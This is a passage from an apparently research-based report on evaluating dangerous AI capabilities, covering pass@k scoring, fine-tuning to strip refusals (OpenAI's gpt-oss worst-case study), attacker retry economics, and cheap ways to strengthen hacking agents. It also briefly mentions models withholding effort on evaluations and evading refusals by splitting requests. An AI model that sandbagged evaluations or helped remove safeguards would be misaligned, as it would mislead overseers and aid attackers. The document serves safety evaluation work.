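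Nine of the 18 versions solved nothing in 9,600 attempts before reinforcement learning, and eight of those still solved nothing afterwards. The exception was the Gemma version in the second row, whose success rate rose to 48%. It improved because it could already occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems, according to its training logs, even though it had failed all 150 test problems. An evaluator who relied on the test problems would have ruled out this ability before training.

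The other nine versions had some success before training, and each scored higher at pass@1 after training than at pass@64 before it. In this task, a few successes in 64 attempts reliably indicated that training would work, but the pass@64 score was far from an upper bound on the score after training.

### Reasons to prefer other versions

Many of a base model's failures have little to do with the ability an evaluator wants to measure. Bansal and colleagues had to put eight worked examples in each prompt because their base model could not reliably follow a request to answer a question, while the trained versions needed no examples. The base model scored higher with eight examples than with the other numbers they tried, so its score depended partly on the prompt. For a dangerous task, somebody would have to write such examples, and the examples might reveal part of the answer.

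Formatting errors were also common in Duan's study. On 146 of the 395 problems that the mathematics base model rarely solved, more than a quarter of its samples had no properly marked final answer. Duan left these problems out of the main analysis because training could raise the score on them just by fixing the format.

Extra attempts make up for some of these failures when a question has a single answer. But the failures compound on long tasks, and Zhai and colleagues found that an agent trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its starting model by a wider margin as k grew.

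Fine-tuning on the hazardous task is a more direct test, because the evaluator trains the model and measures the result instead of inferring from rare successes what training might achieve. The same training can remove refusals and teach the model to use the tools. Fine-tuning costs more than sampling, and it requires suitable data and people who know how to train models well.

Repeated sampling cannot correct for a model that withholds effort on every attempt. Fine-tuning might bring out the hidden ability, although Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples they don't have, such as software flaws of a kind no human has discovered.

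### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous risk assessment for an open release should test the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make to the model. Before the release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

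The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They started with a nearly final version rather than the base model. This version had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and they gave it more. To remove the refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

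For biology, the model was trained to search the web and to work with specialist datasets, including one of laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat an expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a helpful-only model with a browser would probably have shown much of it.

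For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges held out of training rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

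The researchers also tried training the model to imitate another model's successful runs and having it choose the best of several proposed actions at each step. Neither added more than four points. But by extending the pass@k curve, they estimated that the model would reach 75% on the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. This extrapolation suggests that even an evaluation that includes fine-tuning can understate a model's hacking ability if it allows too few attempts.

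OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others, and it matched or trailed o3 on the hacking tests. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, which contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

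Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of gpt-oss's potential. Their training data was fairly small, their agent tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models to see how much its release would add to the capabilities already available. They warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical capability.

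Even a fine-tuned model's score is therefore a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about safety testing in general, and adds that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

In October, METR (2025) published an outside review of OpenAI's fine-tuning method, which did not cover the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's approach to releasing its Inkling models. The company tests the models, releases them in stages, and studies whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

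The 2025 results are weak evidence about the risks of current models. At the time, OpenAI judged all the models it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity, but a year later it designated Astra Critical. An attacker who fine-tuned a model like Astra would start with a much more capable model.

### How easily training raises a 10% success rate

Anthropic's original ten-attempt rule relied on the assumption that a 10% success rate would be easy to raise. Some experiments support this. In Qu's toy task, a version that succeeded on 6% of attempts reached 45% after training. Muzsai and colleagues also found a large gain after short training on hacking challenges.

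Other results are much less favourable. Yang compared two AIME problems that the model solved 11% of the time before training. After training, it usually solved one and never solved the other. Sampling error does not explain the split, which appeared in each half of the samples. In Duan's study, the ten training runs on the mathematics base model each raised success rates on rarely solved problems by an average of only 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. The model would still be far from reliably solving a typical problem that started at 5%.

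Some problems stay hard even when the model trains on them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics problems and tracked the ones each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems stayed below 10% in all three training runs, even though the model had sometimes solved them during training. The researchers tried giving the model more correct attempts to learn from, larger groups of attempts and worked solutions from another model, but these problems still lagged behind.

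The researchers' label for these problems, "unlearnable", is too strong. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest model and found that success rates on these problems rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 training steps. Over the same number of steps, success rates rose by about 11 points on the other hard problems and 38 points on problems that started with a success rate of 10% or more.

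This gives the 10% line some support, but the last group also includes problems that the model already solved much more often. The line is also hard to apply with few attempts. When Chakma and colleagues used 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems with a solve rate at or below 10% in either of two repeated evaluations were at or below 10% in both.

The gains seem to depend on how closely the training matches the task and how much training the model has already had. Muzsai and colleagues trained an inexperienced agent on the same types of challenge they later tested it on, whereas OpenAI started with an extensively trained agent and tested it on harder challenges than it had trained on.

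A 10% success rate is therefore a good reason to run a fine-tuning test, but it can't show what the result would be. A developer that cannot afford the test can still assume, to be safe, that a model with a 10% success rate has the capability.

### What outside evaluators can test

Outside evaluators can test only the versions that a company gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers, and the company may let them query a helpful-only version. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. White-box access covers the whole model and lets evaluators fine-tune it.

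Most outside evaluators get black-box access, often for only a few days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rate limits may also prevent evaluators who must wait for the public version from making enough attempts for reliable statistics.

The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access may suit cases where a decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Rule-out evaluations are often used for such decisions. With wider access, an evaluator could leak what they learn about the safeguards or misuse a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, for instance by letting evaluators fine-tune a model through a controlled interface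 without giving them its weights.

Evaluators can learn a lot from testing several versions of a model. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several variants of one snapshot, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had no biological safeguards, one lacked only the separate filters that screen requests and answers, and others had the full protections of the public product.

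SecureBio used the variant without safeguards to measure the model's abilities. Tests of the variant without filters showed that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. The filters in the full product had hidden this weakness by blocking the requests. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, but had the updated variants for only the last seven.

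### The choice for closed and open-weight models

For a closed model, the main test should use a helpful-only version of the release candidate, because an API user who got past the safeguards could reach something close to it. If possible, this version should come from the same snapshot as the release candidate, since Anthropic suspected that its earlier helpful-only snapshot was weaker than the final model. The evaluators also need good tools and prompts. Barnett and Thiergart report that better software around the model raised its single-attempt score on one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5% to 71%.

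The released version needs a separate test to measure how well its safeguards work. Fine-tuning on the hazardous task is worthwhile if the helpful-only score is close to a threshold, if the developer sells fine-tuning, or if someone could plausibly steal the weights. Testing the base model is most useful during development, as an early but incomplete warning. If the base model solves a hazardous task that the finished model does not, the developer can fine-tune the finished model on similar tasks to see whether it regains the ability.

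For an open-weight model, the developer should mainly test the fine-tuned version. Refusals and filters offer little protection once attackers have the weights, so a low score that depends on them is poor evidence of safety. A developer that publishes both a base model and an instruction-tuned one should fine-tune both, because Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the base model may respond differently to training. The score should also be well below the threshold, since attackers can keep the weights and apply training methods that did not exist at the time of testing.

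## Judging whether repeated attempts would help an attacker

A high pass@k score indicates a real threat only if the attacker can recognise which attempt worked, try again after failures, avoid being caught or locked out, and pay for every attempt. Evaluators meet these conditions almost automatically because they have an answer key, a test environment they can restart and usually no opponent.

Hacking often meets these conditions too, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). An attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, because success yields access or hidden information. The rewards can also justify a lot of computing, with ransomware alone estimated to bring in over a billion dollars a year. The attacker can start again if the target is a program on their own machine or exists in many identical copies.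 A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords doesn't allow this, because earlier failures change what the attacker can do next, so Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for such targets.

In practice, the number of attempts depends on how often defenders notice a failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, defenders notice a share d of the failed attempts, and the attacker has to stop once they notice one. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

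p / (p + d(1 − p)).

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the attacker can keep trying until defenders notice a failure. The attacker's chance of succeeding is 84% if defenders notice 1% of failures, 34% if they notice 10%, and less than 10% if they notice half. If nobody is watching, 30 attempts give a 79% chance of at least one success.

### Software, networks and laboratories

Analysing a program offline meets all four conditions. The attacker can test thousands of ideas on a private copy, and each failure uses only computing time. Pass@k at a large k is a fair measure of this part of an attack. The finished exploit still has to work on the victim's system, which may run a different version or have extra protections, and the attacker may get only one try there.

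Live networks vary much more than test ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small, undefended networks, and AISI gives the model initial access at the start. Success rates on them are a poor guide to success against a defended network.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested how much a defender changes the result of an attack. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks for an hour at a time, first without defenders and then with AI agents defending. They scored the attacker by the number of flags (hidden strings) it captured.

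| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Agents protecting every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros overstate how well a real company could defend itself. On the larger network, the defending agents blocked all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable, and few businesses could operate that way. The defenders also had administrator access. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose model was one of the defenders, or for a company that supplies cyber ranges. Still, the results show that an attacker's success rate on an undefended network may not carry over to a defended one, whatever the value of k.

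The middle row shows how an attacker can get a second chance on a live network. On the smaller network, the agent defended one web server, and the attacker got in through another with the same flaw. Identical machines give an attacker several copies of the target, at least until defenders fix them all. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can likewise try each of a thousand companies once. Wei and colleagues also point out that attackers can use information about a target to build an imitation and practise on it, so some of their failures happen where nobody sees them.

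Laboratory biology meets the conditions least well. A novice can easily ask a model the same question a hundred times but can test only a few of the answers, because experiments take time and materials. Repeated purchases also give suppliers more chances to notice something odd. An experiment can fail because of poor technique, so failure doesn't show that the model's advice was wrong. An experienced team would be better at picking the promising answers. Some of the work happens on a computer, where retrying is easy, but the results are then only as reliable as the software that checks them.

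### A 2025 experiment with hacking agents

Wei and colleagues measured what an attacker could gain from retrying and from other cheap improvements. They used existing agent software to test Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight, instruction-tuned model, on three benchmarks. These were InterCode CTF (drawn from a hacking competition for high-school students), 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition, and Cybench. By default, the model had 12 runs per challenge, with up to 20 rounds of interaction in each. They assumed an attacker who had no help from experts or stronger models and knew only whether each attempt had succeeded.

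They tried five ways to improve the agent, the last three only on InterCode.

| Method | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the agent up to ten times from the start | Higher scores on all three benchmarks, with shrinking gains |
| More interaction | Raises the limit from 10 rounds per attempt to 30 | Higher scores on all three, though the agent often got stuck repeating one command |
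| Prompt refinement | Has the model improve its own task prompt after each failure | Higher scores than repeated sampling |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs at practice challenges | Higher scores on new challenges, but less varied attempts after longer training |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign how the agent plans and uses its tools | Higher pass@1, with erratic progress |

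The researchers then compared the methods on 36 InterCode challenges they had kept for testing. The attacker could use eight GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, at a total cost of less than $36. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the challenges in a single attempt. On resettable targets, the attacker could raise that score by more than 40%, to above 81%.

Part of this gain comes from a difference in scoring. The 58% is for single attempts, while the improved score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. That is a sensible way to measure what an attacker could achieve, but the gain doesn't mean that each attempt became 40% more likely to work.

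Prompt refinement did best, although it needed only one extra call to the model after each failure. The model read the record of its latest failed run and its earlier changes to the prompt, then wrote an addition to the prompt for the next run. These attempts aren't independent, so the standard pass@k estimator doesn't apply to them. Pass@k misses this gain, as it would miss Mythos 5.1's improvement from reading earlier reports.

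The researchers self-trained the model on only 33 successful runs from the practice challenges, for either 5 or 10 epochs. The 5-epoch version beat the original model on the test challenges at every k they tried. The 10-epoch version had a higher pass@1 on the practice challenges, but its attempts were more alike, and it scored lower at larger k on both sets. An attacker with only one try at a target might accept that loss of variety, but one who can retry would do better to stop training earlier.

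Only some of these methods suit a target that can't be reset. Repeated sampling and prompt refinement both need a fresh start after each failure. Self-training and workflow refinement take place before the attack, but they require practice challenges and more computing, so an attacker with a small budget gains less from them. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing targets that can be reset separately from those that can't. They also want evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and the interaction limit until scores stop improving, and to show that they have.

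The numbers are out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench in single attempts, according to the Anthropic report that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, so retries could add little on that benchmark. Measuring how much retries help a current model would require much harder challenges.

### Separate attempts or one long one

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker should interact more and learn from failures. But Dong and Shigida (2026) found in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* that starting over each time worked better on programming problems.

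The researchers used 216 problems from the contest website Codeforces, all published after the release of the models they tested. In one set-up, the model wrote a complete program in a single call, without tools, and started over if the program failed. In another, an agent could write, run and debug code over many calls. Both could submit programs to the website's judge and learn whether they were correct. At every level of spending up to $2 per problem, the independent calls solved more problems than the agent, for every model and level of difficulty. They also solved more when the researchers compared equal numbers of calls, and they still did better when the agent's budget was split into three separate runs.

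An AI model that reviewed the agent's failures found that the most common weakness was an algorithm too slow for the problem. The agent also tended to keep adjusting a bad idea instead of looking for a new one, whereas a fresh call starts without one. Long runs were also expensive, and on one problem the researchers studied closely, the agent's cost rose roughly with the square of the number of calls.

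Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one try costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C pays for C/c tries, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(C/c). With a large enough budget, the best choice is therefore the method with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose a single call costs 5 cents and works 5% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and works half the time. The single call scores 1.03 and the agent 0.69. With $2, the attacker could make 40 calls and have an 87% chance of at least one success, or run the agent twice and have a 75% chance. But if the attacker gets only one try, the agent is ten times as likely to succeed.

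The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A Codeforces problem contains everything needed to solve it, so one call can produce a full solution. A hacking agent often has to open files and run commands to learn about the task. If it has no chance of succeeding in a single call, repeating single calls will not help. Prompt refinement also keeps much of the benefit of a fresh start, because each new run begins with a short note about the previous run instead of that run's full history. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework and limit their conclusion to self-contained problems.

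Looking for a flaw in a short piece of code is a similar task. Evaluators who test it only with long agent runs may overestimate what an attack would cost, so they should also try many cheap, independent calls.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker always knows which attempts succeeded. This is true in a hacking competition, because the flag either works or doesn't. In real attacks, success is sometimes harder to judge. A crash shows that a program has a bug but not that an attacker can exploit it, and the defending agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* could set up decoy services.

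Even a small error rate in the checker matters when successes are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right result but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one right result and ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted results are right.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts any given attempt is s = tp + f(1 − p). Someone who makes N attempts and uses one accepted result at random gets a right one with probability

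(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so more attempts can't raise the product above the first factor, which is 9% in the example. If t is 1, the formula has the same form as the one for detection, because acting on a wrong result ends the search just as being caught does.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right (pass@k) | Chance that the attacker uses a right one |
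|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 9.1% |

At ten attempts the checker's mistakes hardly matter, but at 1,000, pass@k is seven times the attacker's actual chance of success. The difference shrinks if the attacker can try every result the checker accepts. The checker cuts 1,000 candidates to about 11, and someone could test 11 exploits on a private copy of the target in an afternoon, though 11 laboratory experiments would take much more work.

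*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), shows the ceiling in practice. The researchers had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran that program through a much more thorough set. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and fail the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

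The researchers also gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, each of the four models they studied did best with five attempts or fewer, even though there was no penalty for the number of attempts. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. The rate of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts because the models solved easy problems early, leaving hard ones on which a wrong program was more likely to pass. The rate rose much more slowly for some models, so they could make more attempts before the penalty outweighed the benefit.

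*Mining or Synthesis?*, by Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts reviewed solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Among solutions that took five to eight attempts, the better of two AI judges found only about half as many errors as the experts did.

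Adding another check helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the one-in-1,000 example, a second checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes would raise the share of accepted results that are right from 9% to 91%. But AI judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight on a set of mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced that share by a quarter, and the success rate rose by about 5 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

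A checker's error rate with one model may not hold for another. In Iyengar's data, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but its wrong programs are closer to being right.

### Answer keys and guessing

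Evaluators normally mark attempts with an answer key, but Stroebl and colleagues note that such perfect checking is "not available for most domains". In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. It found the right answer at least once for 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. For most of the problems where the right answer appeared but wasn't the most common, a user without the key would have no easy way to pick it out.

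The same problem arises with questions about dangerous biology. These questions test whether a model can supply knowledge that a novice lacks, and without that knowledge the novice can't tell which 3 of 100 plausible answers are right.

Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because random guessing among four options reaches 94% at pass@10. Comparing pass@10 scores with those of human experts, who answer each question once, would be meaningless.

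Open questions with few plausible answers have the same weakness. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction-tuned model, which they call the base model, on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model scored 100% when given 8,192 attempts per problem.

They propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Someone guessing among four options is right about 25% of the time on every question, so with enough attempts per question they would score close to zero at τ = 50%. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

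k(1 − τ)^(k−1).

At k = 10, 94% of the weight falls on values of τ below 25%, where guessing on a four-option test is enough.

The measure also shows that a base model's advantage can come from problems it rarely solves. On probability problems unlike those used in training, the base model beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning at large k, but its score fell sharply once the researchers required just 2.5% of its attempts to be right. That is a good reason to discount the advantage on a knowledge test, but not for an exploit that the attacker can test in private, because a 2.5% success rate gives an even chance of success within 28 attempts.

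### Choosing a score for each hazard test

The right score depends on how the attacker would check results and what a failure would cost them.

| Hazard test | Main score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or exploiting flaws in software that the attacker can copy | Pass@k | The attacker can run each exploit in private and see whether it works |
| Breaking into a defended live network | Pass@1 with defenders present, and how often they notice | Failures can alert defenders, who then change the target |
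| Avoiding detection | Pass@1 | A failure usually means that someone has noticed |
| Multiple-choice or short-answer questions | Pass@1, or the accuracy of the most common answer | The attacker has no answer key |
| Open-ended laboratory advice | Pass@1 | The attacker can test only a few suggestions |
| Biological designs that software can score | Neither: the success rate of the design that the attacker's software would pick | The software may pick a bad design even if a good one is available |
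| Laboratory work by people using the model | Neither: the share of people who succeed, compared with a group without the model | The result already includes their repeated questions and mistakes |

Pass@k at a small k may also suit attacks on live networks if the attacker has many similar targets and would be satisfied with any of them.

Irregular already uses different scores for different tests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of its 22 short challenges at least once, while for full attack scenarios it reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These choices mostly fit the table, but for the short challenges on avoiding detection, the average success rate, which Irregular also publishes, is more useful.

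Evaluators may still want to run many attempts even when an attacker couldn't make that many, because a rare success can be a reason to run a fine-tuning test. They can use pass@k on laboratory questions for this purpose if guessing is unlikely to succeed and an expert checks the reasoning behind the right answers. A high score would not be evidence that a novice could already get the same help.

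The case for scoring base models at pass@k is strongest in the first row of the table. A base model's advantage comes mainly from problems it solves in perhaps 1% of attempts or fewer. At a 1% success rate, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong results would leave the attacker with about as many wrong results as right ones. Only an attacker with a nearly perfect checker could benefit much from this advantage, and they would also need the base model's weights.

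## Estimating rare success from a limited number of runs

An attacker with a private copy of a program can try thousands of exploits, while developers have usually given a model 8 to 30 attempts per hazard task. Evaluators therefore have to estimate success over many attempts from far fewer runs, which is hardest when every run fails.

### When every run fails

If a model's success rate is p, ten independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^10. That probability is 5% when p is 26%, so after ten failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26%. If more runs all fail, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, or about 3% after 100.

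A limit on what many attempts could achieve takes far more failures. To show with 95% confidence that k attempts have at most a chance r of producing a success, an evaluator needs

k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

failures in a row.

| Claim about the task | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 50% chance of success | 5 failures | 44 | 433 |
| At most a 10% chance | 29 | 285 | 2,844 |
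| At most a 1% chance | 299 | 2,981 | 29,808 |

The UK AI Security Institute paid $10 for an average long hacking run. At that price, the 30,000 failures in the last cell would cost about $300,000 for a single task. If 100 runs all fail, pass@100 could still be as high as 95%.

Combining failures across several tasks can limit the average pass@k. Ten failures on each of 100 tasks, for example, limit the average pass@100 to 26%. But this limit is not reassuring if an attacker needs only one of those tasks to work, because the same results are consistent with a success rate of 0.3% on every task. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts at each task would almost certainly solve at least one.

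Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a small sample misses. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and counted unsafe responses, which an attacker would regard as successes. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe response to 4,923 of the prompts in five tries, but it gave at least one to 16% of these in a separate run of 150 tries. Gemma 3n E4B gave no unsafe response to 5,610 prompts in five tries, but it gave at least one to 3.8% of these in the longer run. Five tries were enough to measure Qwen's overall rate of unsafe responses, which was 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but they missed many prompts that occasionally worked.

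Some of these late discoveries may be labelling errors, since the AI judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled responses. The results also suggest where to look for rare successes. The researchers trained a simple model on the five-try results and the wording of the prompts, then used it to rank the prompts that had produced nothing unsafe in those tries. The top tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden cases and 19% of Gemma's.

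### Why average success follows a power law

On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. At a 1% success rate, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Averaged over a benchmark, it falls much more slowly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of problems solved kept growing as attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

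The curves often fit the formula

pass@k ≈ exp(−a k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants. Once most tasks are solved, the share still unsolved is about a k^(−b). This is a power law, in which ten times as many attempts always divide the unsolved share by the same number.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes the difference to variation in difficulty across tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at half the tasks, 1% at a quarter of them, 0.1% at an eighth, and so on. The unsolved share is then 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves most of the next group of tasks, and the harder groups that remain contain half as many tasks in total as before.

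*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose the density of tasks with success rate p is about c p^(b−1) when p is near zero. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting z = kp gives

average failure ≈ c k^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = c Γ(b) k^(−b),

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and Γ is the gamma function.

Not every benchmark follows this pattern. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k if very hard tasks are rare enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found no power law in repeated attempts to make the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests. If a model can never solve some tasks, the unsolved share levels off. Which pattern applies depends on the tasks with the lowest success rates, and a small sample contains almost no successes on them.

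### Predicting pass@k from a small sample

The simplest way to forecast pass@k is to plot the measured values on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why this works badly. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are noisier than others. The power law that the line assumes may also hold only at values of k larger than those sampled. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%.

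Their own method models the success rates of individual tasks:

1. Assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.
2. Give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks tie, choose the one with the fewest attempts, and choose at random if they still tie. Continue until the budget runs out.
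3. Find the α and β that make the results most likely. The probability of s successes in b attempts at a task is C(b, s) B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function.
4. Predict pass@k as 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

The second step shifts attempts away from easy tasks, which provide little information about success at large k. The paper's formula for the best allocation gives the most attempts to tasks with a success rate near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 when k is 1,000. The last step builds in a power law, with the predicted failure rate falling as k^(−α) when k is large.

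Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from programming contests, competition mathematics and a set of harmful requests, with three to six models for each. They used an average of roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, then compared the predictions with the full record. Their predictions were the most accurate overall, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of other methods. An earlier way of fitting a beta distribution consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, which could lead an evaluation to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability.

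The method did even better in a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total. Its typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 17 points for the earlier method with attempts spread evenly across tasks. But the simulated success rates followed a beta distribution exactly, which is the method's main assumption.

Adaptive sampling helps most when a few hard tasks are mixed with many easy ones. When most tasks are hard, as they often are in a rule-out evaluation, it divides the budget almost evenly and so has little or no advantage. Kazdan and colleagues also say that, on real data, they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the new fitting method.

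### What a few runs per task leave open

Any forecast of pass@k for k larger than the number of runs per task relies on an assumption about how success rates vary across tasks. For example, an evaluator who runs each task only once can't distinguish a model that occasionally solves every task from one that always solves the same few, no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a similar ambiguity remains for any fixed number of attempts. If every task gets n attempts, the results determine pass@k for k up to n, but in general not for larger k, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Adding tasks makes the existing estimates more precise, but determining pass@k for larger k generally requires more attempts per task.

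To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used public data from Brown and colleagues, which include 10,000 attempts per problem by instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. They calculated the results that 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems would give, then found the lowest and highest pass@1,000 consistent with those results.

| Model and problems | Range with 16 attempts | Range with 64 attempts | Value from 10,000 attempts |
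|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition mathematics | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% | 93.3% |
| 70B, competition mathematics | 92.5% to over 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 70B, primary-school mathematics | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 70B, programming contests | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% | 28.7% |

The narrow ranges at 64 attempts are encouraging, but they leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks. Singh and Singh also give a simple interval that allows for it. For a realistic number of programming problems with 16 attempts each, this interval typically runs from about 10% to almost 100%. It is deliberately cautious, and a method that used all the data would give a narrower one.

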